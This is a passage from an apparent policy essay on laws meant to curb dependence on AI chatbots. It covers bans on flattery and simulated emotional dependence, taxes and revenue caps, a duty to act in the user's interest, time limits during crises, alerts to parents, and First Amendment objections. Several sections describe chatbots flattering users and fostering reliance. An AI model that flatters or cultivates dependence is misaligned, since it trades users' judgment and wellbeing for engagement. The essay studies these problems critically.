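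Flattery is harder to define. The New York law bans it for minors without distinguishing it from encouragement. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories were broad or undefined. The forum's analysis raises the same problem with Washington's ban on "excessive praise" and Oregon's ban on replies to minors that simulate emotional dependence.

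The penalties make this vagueness expensive. New York can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so one flattering reply to each of 100,000 minors could in theory cost a company $2.5 billion. A court is unlikely to award that much, but a cautious company might stop its chatbot from praising a teenager's essay even when the essay is good. A regulator could reduce this risk by judging a model's average behaviour across a standard set of conversations instead of penalising single replies.

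A company can also obey a design rule without reducing dependence. New York bans replies to minors that present something as the chatbot's personal opinion. If Owen were 17, his chatbot couldn't tell him "I think you should go to the party", but it could tell him that going would be polite, and he would rely on that answer just as much.

### Taxes and limits on revenue

As long as dependence is profitable, a company that loses one habit-forming feature has an incentive to look for another. A tax could weaken that incentive. In the first section's example, helping a mildly dependent user costs the company $30 in lost profit and $10 for the fix, but saves it $1 in expected legal and reputational costs.

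| Policy | Company's result per user if it helps |
|---|---|
| No new policy | −$39 |
| Tax that takes half of the $30 profit | −$24 |
| Tax that takes all of it | −$9 |
| Charge of $45 for each user who is still dependent | +$6 |

Even a tax that took the whole profit would not persuade the company to pay for the fix, because the company would gain nothing from Owen's recovery. A charge for each dependent user would persuade it, but someone would have to count them, and the company would have a strong financial interest in a low count.

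The charge could also be too high. In the version of the example where mild dependence does only $40 of harm, a $40 charge would equal the harm and make the fix slightly profitable for the company. But society would lose $1 million, because the company would ignore the $10 of convenience that each user gave up. Without a good estimate of the harm, a government can't tell whether the charge would help.

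Narrower rules about revenue would be easier to apply. Washington restricts chatbots from encouraging minors to buy gifts or spend money to maintain the relationship, and China requires companies to let parents restrict a child's purchases. A legislature could extend these limits to adults by capping monthly spending on extra messages and virtual gifts in companion apps. MiniMax's companion app earns little of its revenue from one-off purchases, so a cap would cost such a business little now. It would also make it harder for companion apps to depend on a few heavy spenders, as online gambling does.

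Companies could replace the extras with a more expensive subscription, so customers would at least know the price in advance. None of this would affect Owen, who buys no extras. A ban on ads in ChatGPT would remove one reason to encourage his everyday questions. It would also remove much of the money that pays for free access, and people who can't afford a subscription would lose the most.

### A duty to act in the user's interest

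Doctors and lawyers have a legal duty to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. If chatbot companies had a similar duty, it would cover every user and any new feature, including features legislators had not anticipated. If a company's own research showed that a new version raised subscription renewals because people had become less confident about deciding alone, the company would have to reject that version, even if nothing in it was deceptive or manipulative.

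China's ban on making dependence a goal of the service comes closest to this, but it is weaker because a company can make people dependent without having that goal. A duty would have to cover effects that the company knew about or could reasonably have measured.

Gambling venues in some countries already have duties like this, with discouraging results. In an analysis of venue records described by Riley and colleagues, Hayer and colleagues found that staff responded appropriately to signs of problem gambling in only 7% of cases. They suggested that the venues' economic interests conflicted with protecting customers. A chatbot company under the same pressure could write long reports about users' well-being while changing very little.

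Outside audits and published trials would make such a duty harder to evade. California's SB 1119 requires audits, but only of child safety, and it keeps the reports confidential when the state's attorney general obtains them. If the duty were vague, a company that feared lawsuits over any unwelcome effect might refuse to give users any personal advice, and small companies might struggle to pay for legal work that OpenAI and Google can easily afford.

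### Adults who choose heavy use

Many adults would resent a government that told them how often they may talk to a chatbot. A lonely man may know that his companion is a machine, enjoy its flattery and have no wish to cut down. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that respect for individual choice underlies the American approach, in which the law intervenes only to prevent extremes such as suicide. Xin contrasts this with China's approach, which treats users as vulnerable and regulates their relationship with the chatbot. New York's second law has since brought American policy closer to China's, but only for minors.

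The objection is strong against binding limits, because a cap would needlessly restrict heavy users who, on reflection, endorse their use. The objection is weaker against rules that leave the choice with the user. If Owen wants to rely less on his chatbot, a setting that helps him do so gives him more control over his life. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment wanted this kind of help with social media.

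A rule that changes only the default can influence people who never look at the settings. A company has to choose some default, and at present it can choose the most profitable one. A regulator could ask a random sample of users which default they prefer, set the default based on their answers, and let any user change it.

### Cutting off people in distress

A time limit could cut someone off during a crisis. If Ruth is typing out a plan to kill herself when her two hours run out, locking her out could be more dangerous than giving her a mediocre reply. One of Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees also suggested that people without family or money may have no other support.

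Exempting anyone in crisis from a time limit would be unreliable, because companies' detection systems miss some real crises and a user who wanted more time could get it by pretending to be suicidal. A safer rule would stop new conversations after the limit but let the current one finish, with a crisis line always available. Reminders and most design rules avoid the problem because they don't end the conversation.

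Some design rules create new dangers. The New York law forbids a minor's chatbot to use information about the user's mental health that it acquired more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make companion chatbots less personal and perhaps less habit-forming. But if Ruth were 17 and described her plan on Monday night, the law, read literally, would prevent the chatbot from considering it on Tuesday night. The law has no exception for emergencies, although the attorney general can issue further rules.

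Compulsory alerts involve another trade-off. California will require companies to tell parents about a child's threats of self-harm, and China requires them to contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user of any age is in mortal danger. Either rule could save Ruth's life, but it could also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot, especially teenagers who are afraid of their parents. FPF notes that a failed Virginia bill on alerting the police or emergency services raised similar privacy and safety concerns.

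### Free speech

American companies will probably challenge some of these laws under the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. If it is, rules about what the chatbot tells people will be the hardest to defend, because courts usually uphold a restriction on the content of speech only if it is narrowly designed to serve a compelling public interest.

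New York's ban on flattery is vulnerable for this reason, since a regulator has to read a reply to decide whether it breaks the law. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not shown that the games caused harm. The evidence that sycophancy harms minors is also limited, and most of the experiments involved adults. If a court struck down the ban on flattery, the rest of the New York law could survive, because the legislature wrote each part to stand alone. FPF reports that California's and Washington's chatbot laws have similar clauses but Oregon's does not.

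Users have speech rights too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged Newsom to veto a California law on addictive social media features for under-16s. It argued that the law's definition was so broad that it would effectively ban young people from social media and cut them off from essential information, Lecher reported. A strict limit on chatbots could also cut teenagers off from answers to questions they can't ask at home.

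Giving governments power over what chatbots tell people also carries a political risk. The Chinese rules that ban fostering dependence also ban content that promotes "historical nihilism" or goes against socialist values. An American official with broad authority to decide which replies are unhealthy could misuse that authority too.

These concerns are much weaker for rules about billing, notifications or leaving an app, because such rules don't depend on the ideas in a conversation. Courts also tend to accept requirements to disclose plain facts, such as how many questions someone has asked this week. They might be less willing to accept a compulsory warning that chatbots weaken people's judgment, because companies could reasonably dispute that claim. If a law required a company to offer Owen a setting in which the chatbot asks for his view first, the law would not ban any reply, and he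 could decide whether to use the setting.
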